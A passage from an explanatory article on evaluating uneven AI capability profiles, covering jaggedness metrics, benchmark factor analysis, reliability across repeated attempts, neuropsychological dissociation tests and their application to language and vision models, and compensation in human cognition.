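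The simulation also showed that the method recovered each agent's relative strengths and weaknesses well, with a correlation of 0.92. But when it analysed each agent separately, it could hardly recover the agent's overall level (0.12), because a more able agent facing harder questions would produce the same results. Assuming one shared baseline for all the agents raised the correlation for overall level to 0.98.

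Some abilities remain hard to separate. The study began with 18 abilities, dropped two because the AI raters disagreed about the demands, and merged the other 16 into eight because many demands tended to occur together. If a system is strong in one of two merged abilities and weak in the other, its profile will show a single level for both.

Even the eight merged abilities overlap heavily. The six real systems correctly answered 59.0% of the questions that required factual memory and 57.3% of those that required planning actions. These percentages are close because nearly every question required both abilities. Yet the estimated levels were 5.59 for factual memory and 1.99 for planning actions. The method can infer a difference this large from the pattern of failures, but the result depends heavily on the demand ratings and the pooling rule.

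The study also doesn't assume that level 4 is equally demanding on every scale. Planning may come out lower partly because its scale is stricter, so the ranking of strengths and weaknesses is less certain than it appears from the numbers. Comparing abilities fairly requires a common scale.

### Measuring unevenness against people

In January 2026, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed using people as the yardstick. For each task, the evaluator takes the model's score x, subtracts the human average μ and divides by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores vary:

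z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 1 means one standard deviation above the human average. Z-scores above 3 count as 3, and those below −3 count as −3, so a single extreme score can't dominate. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores. J is 0 if the model has the same z-score on every task.

Morris and colleagues demonstrate the calculation in their comparison of Gemini models with people. The mathematics scores come from the 2025 AIME, a competition marked out of 15, and the visual puzzle scores come from ARC-AGI-1.

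| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, so it is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model did better on both tests but improved far more on the puzzles, which made its profile smoother.

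Two tasks are too few to measure how uneven a model is, because a different pair could give a different answer, even about which model is smoother. Morris and colleagues present the figures only to illustrate the method and don't endorse the two benchmarks.

These scores also depend heavily on which people the model is compared with. The AIME figures come from people good enough at mathematics to take part in the competition, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts. Ordinary adults would score much lower. Compared with them, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would raise J to 2.01.

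A perfect AIME score gives a z of only 2.50, so once a model is near that ceiling, further progress in mathematics hardly shows in its score, while progress on the puzzles still does. J can then fall even if the real gap between the two abilities stays the same.

J also doesn't locate a weakness. A model with a z of 1 on nine tasks and −3 on a tenth has an average of 0.6 and a J of 1.2. A second model with a z of 1.8 on five tasks and −0.6 on the other five has the same average and the same J. The first has one severe gap, while the second is slightly below average on half the tasks. An evaluator looking for a particular weakness needs the full list of z-scores and information on how often people show gaps of that size.

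### Predicting one score from the others

An evaluator who has some of a model's scores may hope to predict the rest. Statisticians study this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why many scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists describe this pattern with a general factor, or *g*.

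Language models show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that the largest component accounted for 79.4% across 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which analysed answers to individual questions, put the figure at almost 70%.

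The number of further factors is less settled. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an early analysis of 29 models that found several factors and a later one that found a single general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variation. The ADeLe Team attributes such disagreements mainly to researchers including different models and benchmarks.

A strong general factor allows broad but rough predictions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. If that were an ordinary linear correlation, a prediction from one benchmark to another would typically be off by about 73% of the standard deviation of the scores. Using many benchmarks should reduce the error, but a model could still fall well short of its predicted score without being unusual.

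The general factor exists partly because newer models are better at most things. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. If an evaluator compares models of the same age, known scores may therefore predict unknown ones less well than the headline figures suggest.

Smaller patterns can matter too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, borderline component. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, in which they act over many steps, but relatively poor at vision and mathematics. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the rest. With linear methods, which worked best, three factors gave slightly better predictions than one, even though the standard statistical test had supported keeping only one. The reverse was true for methods that use decision trees.

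The most serious limitation is that factor analysis works on differences between models. If all current models lack an ability, they will all score badly on it, so there will be little variation to explain. As the ADeLe Team points out, that ability won't appear as a factor, and neither will one that all models share. The general factor could explain nearly all the variation among models that all lack the same ability.

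Broad benchmarks can also hide a narrow gap by averaging over it. If clock faces make up 1% of a vision benchmark, being unable to read them lowers a model's score by at most one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between models. Even broad skills can be nearly uncorrelated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variation across five benchmarks, yet the correlation between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, was only 0.04.

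Known scores help evaluators estimate how good a model is in general and spot results that don't fit the rest, but they are poor evidence that an untested ability is sound. An evaluator who fills an empty entry in a profile with a score predicted from the general factor assumes that the system has no special weakness there, which the profile should establish.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

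A profile also depends on what counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026, shows how much. They ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would succeed at least once in four attempts, and how often it would succeed in all four. The last column of the table gives their strict score, which requires all 16 answers in a group of variants to be right. All figures are percentages.

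| Model | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | All 16 right in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

All 18 models score between 98.5% and 100% when only one of the 16 answers has to be right. When all 16 have to be right, the five best models average 85.8% and the weakest scores 18.6%.

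Some of this drop follows from arithmetic. A model that independently got each answer right 99% of the time would get 16 in a row only 85% of the time. At 95%, it would do so 44% of the time. A small gap between models on single attempts can therefore become a large one when every attempt must be right. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure.

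How a model's results vary across attempts also helps show what kind of weakness it has. Giving Astra four attempts instead of one raises its score by only 0.1 points. It almost always fails the same few questions, which suggests that it can't answer them under these conditions. Flash-Lite gains 14.9 points from the extra attempts, so it often fails questions it is able to answer. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions a model failed all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

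These failures can be very narrow. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a group of four, it usually failed only one and got the other three right on every attempt. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions together produced only 11 failures. Kelly and colleagues had designed all four to require the same ability at the same difficulty, and had checked this group by hand. Either the models share a very specific weakness, or that version requires something that people don't notice.

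The wrong answers also cluster by ability, with about 73% caused by errors in visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second AI judge attributed nearly the same share to perception.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in their trial group had got it wrong. The test therefore concentrates on known weaknesses, and its figures don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general. It is better evidence of where and how models fail than of how often users will see a failure.

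An ADeLe score marks the level at which a model succeeds half the time, which few people would call reliable. An evaluator can use the same curve to find the level at which the model succeeds 95% of the time. For an ability of 4.3, that is level 2.8 if the steepness s is 2, and only 1.4 if s is 1. Two systems with the same ability score can therefore differ greatly in what they do dependably. Even the 95% success rate is an average over all the questions at a level, so a model that achieves it may still fail one particular version of a question every time.

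## What a gap between two test scores can prove

A gap between a system's scores on two tasks can mean that it has one ability and lacks the other, but it can also come from chance, from one test being harder, or from a shortage of something both tasks need, such as time to reason. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thinking, have worked on this problem since the nineteenth century because they too have to judge individual cases from test scores. Evaluators can use their statistical methods to check whether an AI system's gap is unusual. Inferring from a gap how the system is organised inside is much harder.

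### Single and double dissociations

A dissociation is a gap between two scores that is unusual in the reference population, the people or AI systems whose scores define what is normal. If one case shows such a gap, it is a single dissociation. Neuropsychologists call it classical if the case scores normally on one task and abnormally low on the other, and strong if both scores are abnormally low but one is much worse. *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* describes a patient, AA, who still knew about tools but had lost knowledge of actions. This dissociation is classical if AA's tool scores are normal, and strong if they are abnormally low but still much better than the action scores.

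One patient like AA can't show that the brain handles tools and actions separately. Questions about actions may be harder, in which case any injury might affect them first. A second patient with the opposite pattern would rule out this explanation, and the two patients would form a double dissociation. In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that researchers need this double pattern to show that an injury has affected a specific function.

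*Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) credits Teuber with the first clear working definition of a double dissociation, but traces the idea back to a French physician in 1825. One example is from aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting, typically name objects better than actions, while people with fluent forms of aphasia more often name actions better than objects.

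### From a double dissociation to separate functions

Suppose model P reads charts badly but does arithmetic normally, while model Q does the reverse. The argument that the two tasks depend on separate functions goes like this:

1. P is worse than Q at charts, and Q is worse than P at arithmetic.
2. These differences are real and do not come from measurement error.
3. P and Q work in basically the same way, apart from their weaknesses.
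4. If both tasks depended on a single function, and more of it always helped, the model with less of it could not beat the other at either task.
5. So the tasks depend on at least two functions, and each can be weak while the other is normal.

The argument is valid, so the disputes are about whether its premises hold and how much its conclusion means. Neuropsychologists usually assume that the third premise holds for people before an injury, but it is doubtful for two AI models from different companies, which may differ in architecture and training data. An evaluator can come closer to meeting it by comparing versions of the same model, or by damaging one model in two different ways. A normal score also proves less if the model reached it by a substitute method.

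For a capability profile, an evaluator often needs only the weaker conclusion that a good arithmetic score is poor evidence of good chart reading. A single model with a well-established gap between the two scores is enough to show this, at least for that model.

### Testing whether a gap is unusual

An evaluator can look for a deficit by checking whether the system's z-score is unusually low. With only ten reference models, though, the evaluator knows the average and the spread only roughly, and this method makes low scores look rarer than they are. The psychologists Crawford and Howell popularised a corrected test in 1998, which Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, explain along with its successors:

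t = (score − mean) / (s√((n + 1)/n))

Here n is the number of reference cases and s is their standard deviation. The evaluator compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for more extreme values when the group is small. This gives an estimate of the share of the reference population that would score lower.

Rittmo and McIntosh apply the test to a well-known patient, DF, whose brain damage affected her ability to see shapes. Most people feel that the smaller of two equally heavy objects is heavier. When DF judged the objects by sight, this illusion measured 0.03 for her, against an average of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.08 among 28 healthy people. Her t is −1.72, so about 4.8% of healthy people would score lower. The 95% confidence interval for that percentage runs from about 1% to 12.5%, so it is uncertain how unusual her score is.

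Now imagine an AI system and ten reference models with these results:

| | Reference mean | Reference s | System's score | z-score | t | Estimated share scoring lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 70 | 8 | 48 | −2.75 | −2.62 | 1.4% |
| Task B | 75 | 6 | 74 | −0.17 | −0.16 | 44% |

A deficit on task A and a normal score on task B are not enough to show a classical dissociation, because a system could get those two labels by scoring just below the cut-off on A and just above it on B. Crawford and colleagues therefore also require the gap between the scores to be unusual. *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia* applied this rule to people with lifelong difficulty in recognising faces. Two of the four people it examined for a dissociation scored normally on every measure of object recognition, yet the paper reports no dissociation, only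 a systematic association between face and object recognition.

An early test of the gap used this formula:

t = (zA − zB) / √((2 − 2r)(n + 1)/n)

zA and zB are the system's z-scores on the two tasks, and r is the correlation between the tasks in the reference group. If r is high, models that are good at one task are usually good at the other, so large gaps are rare. In the invented case, the difference between the z-scores is −2.58. If r is 0.8, the size of t is about 3.9, and if r is 0.2, it is about 1.9. With 9 degrees of freedom, the usual two-sided 5% cut-off is 2.26. The same two scores therefore count as a dissociation in the first case but not in the second.

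The early test gave too many false positives. Each z-score divides by a standard deviation estimated from the same small group, so each has an error of its own, and the difference between two such scores doesn't follow a t distribution. In 2005, Crawford and Garthwaite replaced it with the Revised Standardized Difference Test, which calculates a corrected value, c:

c² = (−b + √(b² − 4ad)) / 2a

a = (1 + r)(1 − r²)

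b = (1 − r)[4(n − 1)² + 4(1 + r)(n − 1) + (1 + r)(5 + r)]

d = −2(zA − zB)² × n(n − 1)²/(n + 1)

The evaluator then treats c like an ordinary t. The correction matters more when r is high:

| Correlation r | Early test | Revised test | Estimated share with a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 10% |

In simulations, the revised test barely exceeded its stated rate of false positives, even with five reference cases. But when a case was equally and extremely poor at both tasks, with scores eight standard deviations from the mean, the test reported false dissociations up to 35% of the time. A small or old model could be in this position if the evaluator compares it with the best current ones. Crawford and Garthwaite developed Bayesian versions of the test partly because of these false dissociations.

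Tests on single cases also miss many real deficits. Suppose a fault lowers a system's score by two standard deviations. Even with unlimited reference models, a one-sided test at the 5% level would catch only about 64% of such faults, because some of the affected systems would have scored above average without the fault. Rittmo and McIntosh point out that adding reference cases gives a better estimate of the normal spread but doesn't reduce the spread itself.

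### Choosing the reference population

These formulas assume that the reference models are independent samples from a population, which is seldom true of real models. Developers train them on much of the same web text, and many models are built from an earlier model or trained on another model's outputs. If this shared background makes the scores of ten models correlate at 0.5, the ten provide about as much information about the population average as two unrelated models would. Counting them as ten makes the result look more certain than it is. Closely related models also tend to get similar scores, which makes s small, so an ordinary system from another family can look abnormal.

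Shared weaknesses cause the opposite error. This test misses them, as factor analysis does, because a system that is as weak as all ten reference models gets a normal score. Mixing old and new models can also hide a deficit, because the wider spread of scores makes a new model's low score look ordinary.

People are a better reference group for finding weaknesses that all models share, but using them creates other problems. Bates and colleagues warn that healthy adults make so few errors on many clinical tests that their scores hardly vary. Such scores provide almost no evidence of how the tasks relate when performance falls, so the team used large groups of patients instead. On intelligence tests, by contrast, many healthy people's best and worst subtest scores differ by two standard deviations or more, so even a gap of that size can be normal.

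The right comparison group depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Comparing the system with other models shows what is peculiar about it, while comparing it with people shows where human expectations about it will fail. A gap can be unusual in one comparison and ordinary in the other, so a report of a dissociation needs to name the comparison group.

### How false dissociations arise

Random error in the scores is the simplest cause. If task A has only 25 questions, the scores of ten equally able models that each answer 70% correctly on average will have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The 8-point spread in the invented case would then be no evidence that the models differ in ability.

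Random error also lowers the measured correlation between tasks. If the true correlation is 0.8 and half of the variation in each score is error, the measured correlation will be about 0.4. An evaluator who just looks for high scores paired with low ones will find more of these pairs and may mistake chance for a dissociation. Error also makes the gap test more likely to miss a real dissociation.

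Bates and colleagues studied 157 patients in Rome whose scores for naming objects and naming actions correlated at 0.84. One strict rule counts a patient as dissociated only if they score at least one standard deviation above the average on one task and at least one below it on the other. Researchers who ignored the correlation and treated the tasks as independent would expect about nine patients to meet this rule, but none did.

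When two tasks are highly correlated, the gap between a model's scores can be unusual even if neither score is. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and a model scores 0.7 standard deviations above average on one task and 0.7 below on the other. Fewer than 1 in 500 models would have a gap that large. A model two standard deviations below average on both tasks has unusually low scores but no gap.

Different rules also pick out different patients. Bates and colleagues found 20 patients who were above average on one naming task and below average on the other. They found 85 with a rule that took the correlation between the tasks into account and treated about half the population as unusual. Only 14 patients met both rules. The researchers conclude that no rule is right in itself and that outside evidence is needed, such as a matching gap on other tests of the same abilities. Rittmo and McIntosh likewise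 recommend testing each ability with several tasks, on more than one occasion.

Even perfectly reliable scores can mislead if both tasks draw on the same limited resource. Bates and colleagues imagine two patients, one who has lost 25% of some mental capacity and one who has lost 70% of it. On one task, performance falls in proportion to the loss. On another, a loss of up to 30% makes almost no difference, but performance then drops steeply. The scores might look like this, with illustrative figures for the second task:

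| | Capacity left | Proportional task | Task with a steep drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 75% | 75 | 98 |
| Patient 2 | 30% | 30 | 10 |

Patient 1 does better on the second task than on the first, and patient 2 does the reverse. This looks like a double dissociation, but the patients differ only in how much of one resource they have lost. An evaluator can detect this by comparing the two patients on each task. Patient 1 is ahead on both, so the first premise of the argument for separate functions is false. Losing different amounts of one helpful resource can never make each patient better than the other at one of the tasks.

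For an AI system, the shared resource could be the amount of computation it may spend on reasoning. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had more computation, its maths score jumped but its vision score hardly changed. A gap between two tasks at one setting may therefore shrink or reverse at another. Evaluators can check for this by testing both tasks at several settings and plotting the results.

### Reversed association

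Comparing two models' scores on each task rules out a difference in a single trait only if having more of that trait helps with both tasks. But some traits help with one task and hurt another. A cautious model may do better on trick questions and worse on simple ones, so two models that differ only in caution could each outscore the other on one type of question.

Dunn and Kirsner (2003), in *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, returned to a debate they had entered in 1988, when they proposed a stricter pattern called a reversed association. It requires two comparisons. In one, the scores on both tasks change in the same direction, and in the other, they change in opposite directions. These invented scores show the pattern:

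| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 70 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 90 |

From model 1 to model 2, the score on task 1 rises and the score on task 2 falls. From model 2 to model 3, both rise. Caution alone couldn't produce this, because whenever it raised one score it would lower the other. More generally, if a single process drives both scores, and each score either always rises or always falls as the process gets stronger, then the task 2 score must keep rising or keep falling as the task 1 score rises. Here it falls and then rises, so there must be more than one process.

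The argument fails if a score can change direction. For example, if extra reasoning first helps with a task and then causes errors, one process is enough to explain the table.

Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence* also shows that the two processes need not be independent, contrary to what Dunn and Kirsner had thought. Suppose the first process has strength p and the second always equals −p². If the score on task 1 is the sum of the two, it is p − p², which rises from 0.16 to 0.25 as p goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then falls back to 0.16 when p reaches 0.8. If the score on task 2 rises with p throughout, the result is a reversed association, even though the first process completely determines the second. A reversed association can therefore show that there is more than one process, but not that an evaluator could change one without changing the other.

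### Do separate functions mean separate parts?

Dunn and Kirsner's 2003 article drew many replies in the journal *Cortex*, several of them sceptical. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater asks readers to imagine one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another for whom the reverse is true. The same system digests both foods, apart from some small chemical differences, but someone who knew nothing of anatomy might conclude from these two people that the body has a separate system for each.

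In another of Chater's examples, the two tasks don't need different components. A javelin thrower and a shot putter each have blisters from too much practice. Each struggles with their own event but can manage the other, because the two events put pressure on different parts of the same hand. Backup strategies can produce a similar pattern. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write on a blackboard with it. Someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit from a tree.

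The critics found working examples in artificial neural networks. The traditional argument, as David Plaut describes it in *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, assumes that the mind consists of discrete components connected by pathways, and that damage can affect one while leaving the rest intact. In 1995, Plaut described a network that read words by way of their meanings and had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. Still, damage in some places mainly affected its reading of abstract words, while damage in others mainly affected its reading of concrete ones.

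Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett objected that if researchers damage a single network at random many times, the most extreme results can look like double dissociations by chance. A search through many AI models carries the same risk. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 independent models with no special weaknesses, using a 5% cut-off for unusual gaps. The chance of finding at least one unusual gap in each direction is about 85%. With 20 models, it is about 15%. An evaluator who finds a striking pair this way should test both models again with new questions.

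The philosopher Martin Davies defends the method as an inference to the best explanation. On this view, a double dissociation doesn't have to exclude every alternative explanation. Networks like Plaut's add to the possible explanations, and researchers must judge which is the most probable and explains the most. Evidence about where the damage lies can help them choose.

Chater's position is closer to this than his examples suggest. He rejects double dissociation as a general rule for discovering the mind's parts, but accepts that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory can't reproduce it. The two mainly differ over how much support a double dissociation provides before anyone has examined the alternatives. Chater also thinks that brain scans face many of the same objections, since two tasks can activate different brain areas while relying on mostly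 the same mechanisms. *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* (2022) views dissociations more favourably and argues that they support better inferences than scans do.

With AI systems, researchers can supplement test scores by tracing which parts of a model contribute to a task, damaging those parts and running the same test again.

### Language and thought in language models

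The best-known proposed dissociation in language models is between using language correctly and using it to think. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) calls the first formal competence, which includes grammar and knowing which words fit where, such as choosing "are" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep". Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

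There is strong evidence that language and reasoning are separate abilities in people. The brain's language areas respond when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic or follow computer code. Some people with severe aphasia have lost almost all language but can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

Mahowald and colleagues found that the language models of the time had near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. This was a single dissociation, so the functional tasks could simply have been harder to learn. Newer models are much better at reasoning and mathematics, which partly fits that explanation. The mistakes models made in 2024 did not show that fluent language models cannot reason.

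In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for the division inside five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as remembering which box contains an apple. For each task, they searched for a circuit, a small set of the model's internal connections that preserved at least 85% of its performance when the researchers disrupted the rest. On average, the circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections.

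They then compared the circuits using two measures. The first is overlap, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The second is how well one task's circuit performs another task, where a score of 1 means it does as well as the whole model.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median performance on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
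| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The overlap between circuits gives little support for a separate language system, because formal circuits share hardly more with each other than with functional ones. Every circuit also included all of a model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each word's representation separately. These shared blocks resemble Chater's digestive system, but they account for only part of the overlap.

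The second measure gives more support. Hanna and colleagues prefer it because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. Circuits did better on tasks of their own kind, and a statistical grouping put the formal tasks together. But a formal circuit typically recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task. The result suggests that formal tasks share some mechanisms, but not a single language network like the one many neuroscientists describe in the brain. Their methods could not handle larger models, so current leading systems may differ.

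Other researchers damaged models deliberately. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of attention heads that would produce particular symptoms when damaged. Attention heads are the components that let a model draw on earlier words. Damaging one set made a model's output resemble Broca's aphasia, and damaging another made it resemble Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but often makes little sense.

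Even without the heads that had tied in both rankings, the two sets shared 383 heads across the models, against 156 expected by chance, and the overlap was clearly greater than chance in 9 of 13 pairs. If the symptoms came from separate systems, we would expect little overlap. Damage that produced a symptom on one storytelling or description task rarely produced it on another. Very different symptoms can therefore come from partly the same components, as Chater's example of the blistered athletes would suggest.

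### Comparing AI errors with those of patients

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, instead started with something a model lacks and predicted which human errors it would not reproduce. Theories of speech often separate choosing a word by its meaning from assembling its sounds. LLaVA 1.6, an open model that takes images and text, chooses among words but never assembles sounds. If the two stages are separate in people, damage to LLaVA should reproduce patients' errors of meaning but not their errors of sound.

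The patients were 88 people with aphasia after a stroke, who had each named 175 pictures, usually in several sessions. Yang and colleagues added random noise to LLaVA's internal weights, one layer at a time and at many strengths, and collected about 37 million answers to the same pictures. For each type of error, they checked whether the pictures that most often caused it in patients also did so in the model. The table shows five of the eight categories, which also included correct answers:

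| Response | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.42 | 0.29 to 0.54 |
| Nonword related in sound to the right word | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
| Word with a related meaning ("dog" for "cat") | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Word with a similar sound ("mat" for "cat") | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| Nonword unrelated in sound | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 |

Six of the eight categories showed a clear correlation. The other two, sound-alike words and unrelated nonwords, did not, as Yang and colleagues had predicted. They take this as evidence that people use separate stages for meaning and sound.

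The pattern fits the prediction, but the division is less sharp than it looks from the count of six and two. Only one correlation is clearly above zero, but the intervals for related meanings and similar sounds overlap, so the difference between those categories is uncertain. Treating them as different on this evidence would repeat the mistake of calling one score low and another normal without testing the gap. The correlation for sound-alike words also reached 0.27 when the noise was in layer 19, although the highest correlation across 40 layers will look high partly by chance.

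The nonwords are hard to explain with the simple version of the theory. Related nonwords look like errors of sound, yet they matched between patients and a model that has no stage for sound. Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction for them. They suggest that weak word meanings make some pictures prone to these errors, which then arise in different ways in people and in the model. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

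The results were almost identical across 50 sets of random noise, so they are stable for LLaVA, but they may not hold for other models. Pictures that were hard for patients also tended to be hard for four smaller models, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.27. Yang and colleagues say this comparison can't settle whether the difference between meaning and sound errors extends to those models. They propose giving such a model a component that processes speech sounds. If sound-alike errors then began to match, the case for separate stages would be much stronger.

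Clinical tests may also measure something different in a model than in a person. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* that such tests assume human pressures in conversation and examine processes that language models may not have. They adapted a short aphasia test into a text-only version and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the answers. Gemini's agreement with the consensus of human experts was 0.255, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which they describe as comparable to the reliability of individual experts. If so, both human and model ratings are noisy, and an evaluator should be cautious about drawing strong conclusions from a gap between two of them.

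### Vision tests with human norms

*Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave 51 vision tests to three leading models of 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Twenty-nine tests came from sets that clinicians and researchers use with patients, and the rest came from experimental psychology. The instructions told the models to give one definite answer even if unsure, so these were forced trials. The researchers compared the results with those of healthy adults.

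GPT-4o and Claude each scored more than two standard deviations below the human average on 18 of the 50 tests with usable norms, and Gemini did so on 16. An average healthy person would score that low on about one. The models named ordinary objects at least as well as people did, but they did badly at comparing the lengths of lines, matching simple shapes and recognising partly covered objects.

Some of these deficits may be smaller than they sound. If healthy people average 98% on an easy test with a standard deviation of 1 point, a score of 95% counts as clinically impaired. But that can't explain why all three models scored below chance on two tests that involved hidden or partly covered shapes. These models are old, but when Kelly and colleagues gave newer ones simple questions in 2026, visual perception was still the main source of errors.

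Whether a gap looks unusual depends on the reference population. Each model has a gap between recognising objects and judging simple shapes that is striking compared with people. But the models' scores across the 51 tests correlate at more than 0.79, so each model looks ordinary compared with the others. An evaluator who used only other models as the reference group could have missed a weakness that they all share.

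The gap shows that a system can name an object correctly without being good at the simpler judgements that people find easy, so it may recognise objects by a different route than people do. It doesn't show that object recognition and basic vision are separate functions in people. Pairing one of these models with a patient who has the opposite problem wouldn't show that either, because a model and a person don't share the same basic organisation.

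## When success comes by another route: compensation

A gap between two scores reveals a weakness only if the weakness lowers one of them. Someone with a good substitute method can score normally on both tasks, which leaves no gap to find. Psychologists have met this problem in people with dyslexia, autism or brain injuries who do well at things their condition should make difficult. To check how a person succeeded, psychologists mostly change the conditions of the test, and an evaluator can try this on an AI system without seeing inside it.

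### A mismatch between behaviour and ability

Psychologists had no agreed definition of compensation when *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders* (Livingston and Happé, 2017) proposed one for conditions that begin in childhood. The paper defines compensation as the processes that improve a person's behaviour although the underlying difficulty persists. The sign of compensation is therefore that the person does better in practice than a direct test of the ability would suggest.

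Their main example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, which many autistic people find hard. Livingston, Colvert and colleagues (2018), in *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind*, describe one way to compensate for this difficulty. A person who can't tell jokes from lies by intuition might learn the rule that an untrue remark is probably a joke if the speaker is laughing. The rule often works, but it fails when someone laughs while lying.

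Livingston and Happé picture the difficulty as a weight and the compensation as a balloon that lifts it. In its simplest form, this is a subtraction:

visible difficulty = underlying difficulty − compensation

One person might have a difficulty of 10 and compensation of 8, and another a difficulty of 3 and compensation of 1. Both show a visible difficulty of 2. An observer who sees only the 2 can't work out the other numbers, so finding compensation takes a second measurement, of the ability itself. Subtracting compensation from difficulty also assumes that the two are independent, and Livingston and Happé warn that they may not be. For example, people may have to notice a difficulty before they can compensate for it.

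### Shallow and deep compensation

Some workarounds replace more of a missing ability than others. Livingston and Happé compare shallow compensation to a blind person's white stick, which helps its user avoid obstacles but doesn't otherwise replace sight. They compare deep compensation to echolocation, which uses sound to give a person a detailed sense of the surrounding space, as vision does.

Behaviour can also improve without any compensation. The difficulty may really have gone, or the ability may have developed normally but late. Livingston and Happé set out what each explanation predicts, using social skills and theory of mind as the example:

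| Explanation | Everyday situations | Sensitive tests of the ability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow compensation | Skills break down when events are fast or ambiguous | Clear deficit | High effort, and failure under stress |
| Deep compensation | Good | No clear deficit | Possibly slow answers |
| Genuine recovery | Good | No deficit | No more effort than for other people |
| Delayed maturation | Skills may fail when the person has to combine many cues | No clear deficit | Possibly slow answers |

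All four predict good behaviour in a calm, structured assessment, so that kind of assessment can't separate them. Shallow compensation should be the easiest to detect. Deep compensation and genuine recovery differ mainly in how much effort they take, so a test that records only right and wrong answers won't show the difference. Livingston and Happé say that researchers still have to test these predictions.

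### Goldstein's patients

Kurt Goldstein, a German-American neurologist who treated brain-injured soldiers during and after the First World War, described people who appeared to recover because they rarely faced tasks they would fail. In *Functional Disturbances in Brain Damage* (1974), he focuses on patients who could no longer step back from an immediate situation and think about it in general terms. When such a patient failed even a trivial task, he could change within moments from calm and cooperative to agitated, evasive or aggressive. In that state, he also failed tasks he could usually do.

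Over time, these episodes became rarer, although examinations found no improvement in the patients' mental capacities. Goldstein attributed the change to how they lived. They avoided company and kept busy with whatever they did well, even if it meant little to them. They gave every object a fixed place and did things at fixed times, so they rarely faced situations they couldn't handle. He didn't think they had planned this, and he believed many were unaware of their condition.

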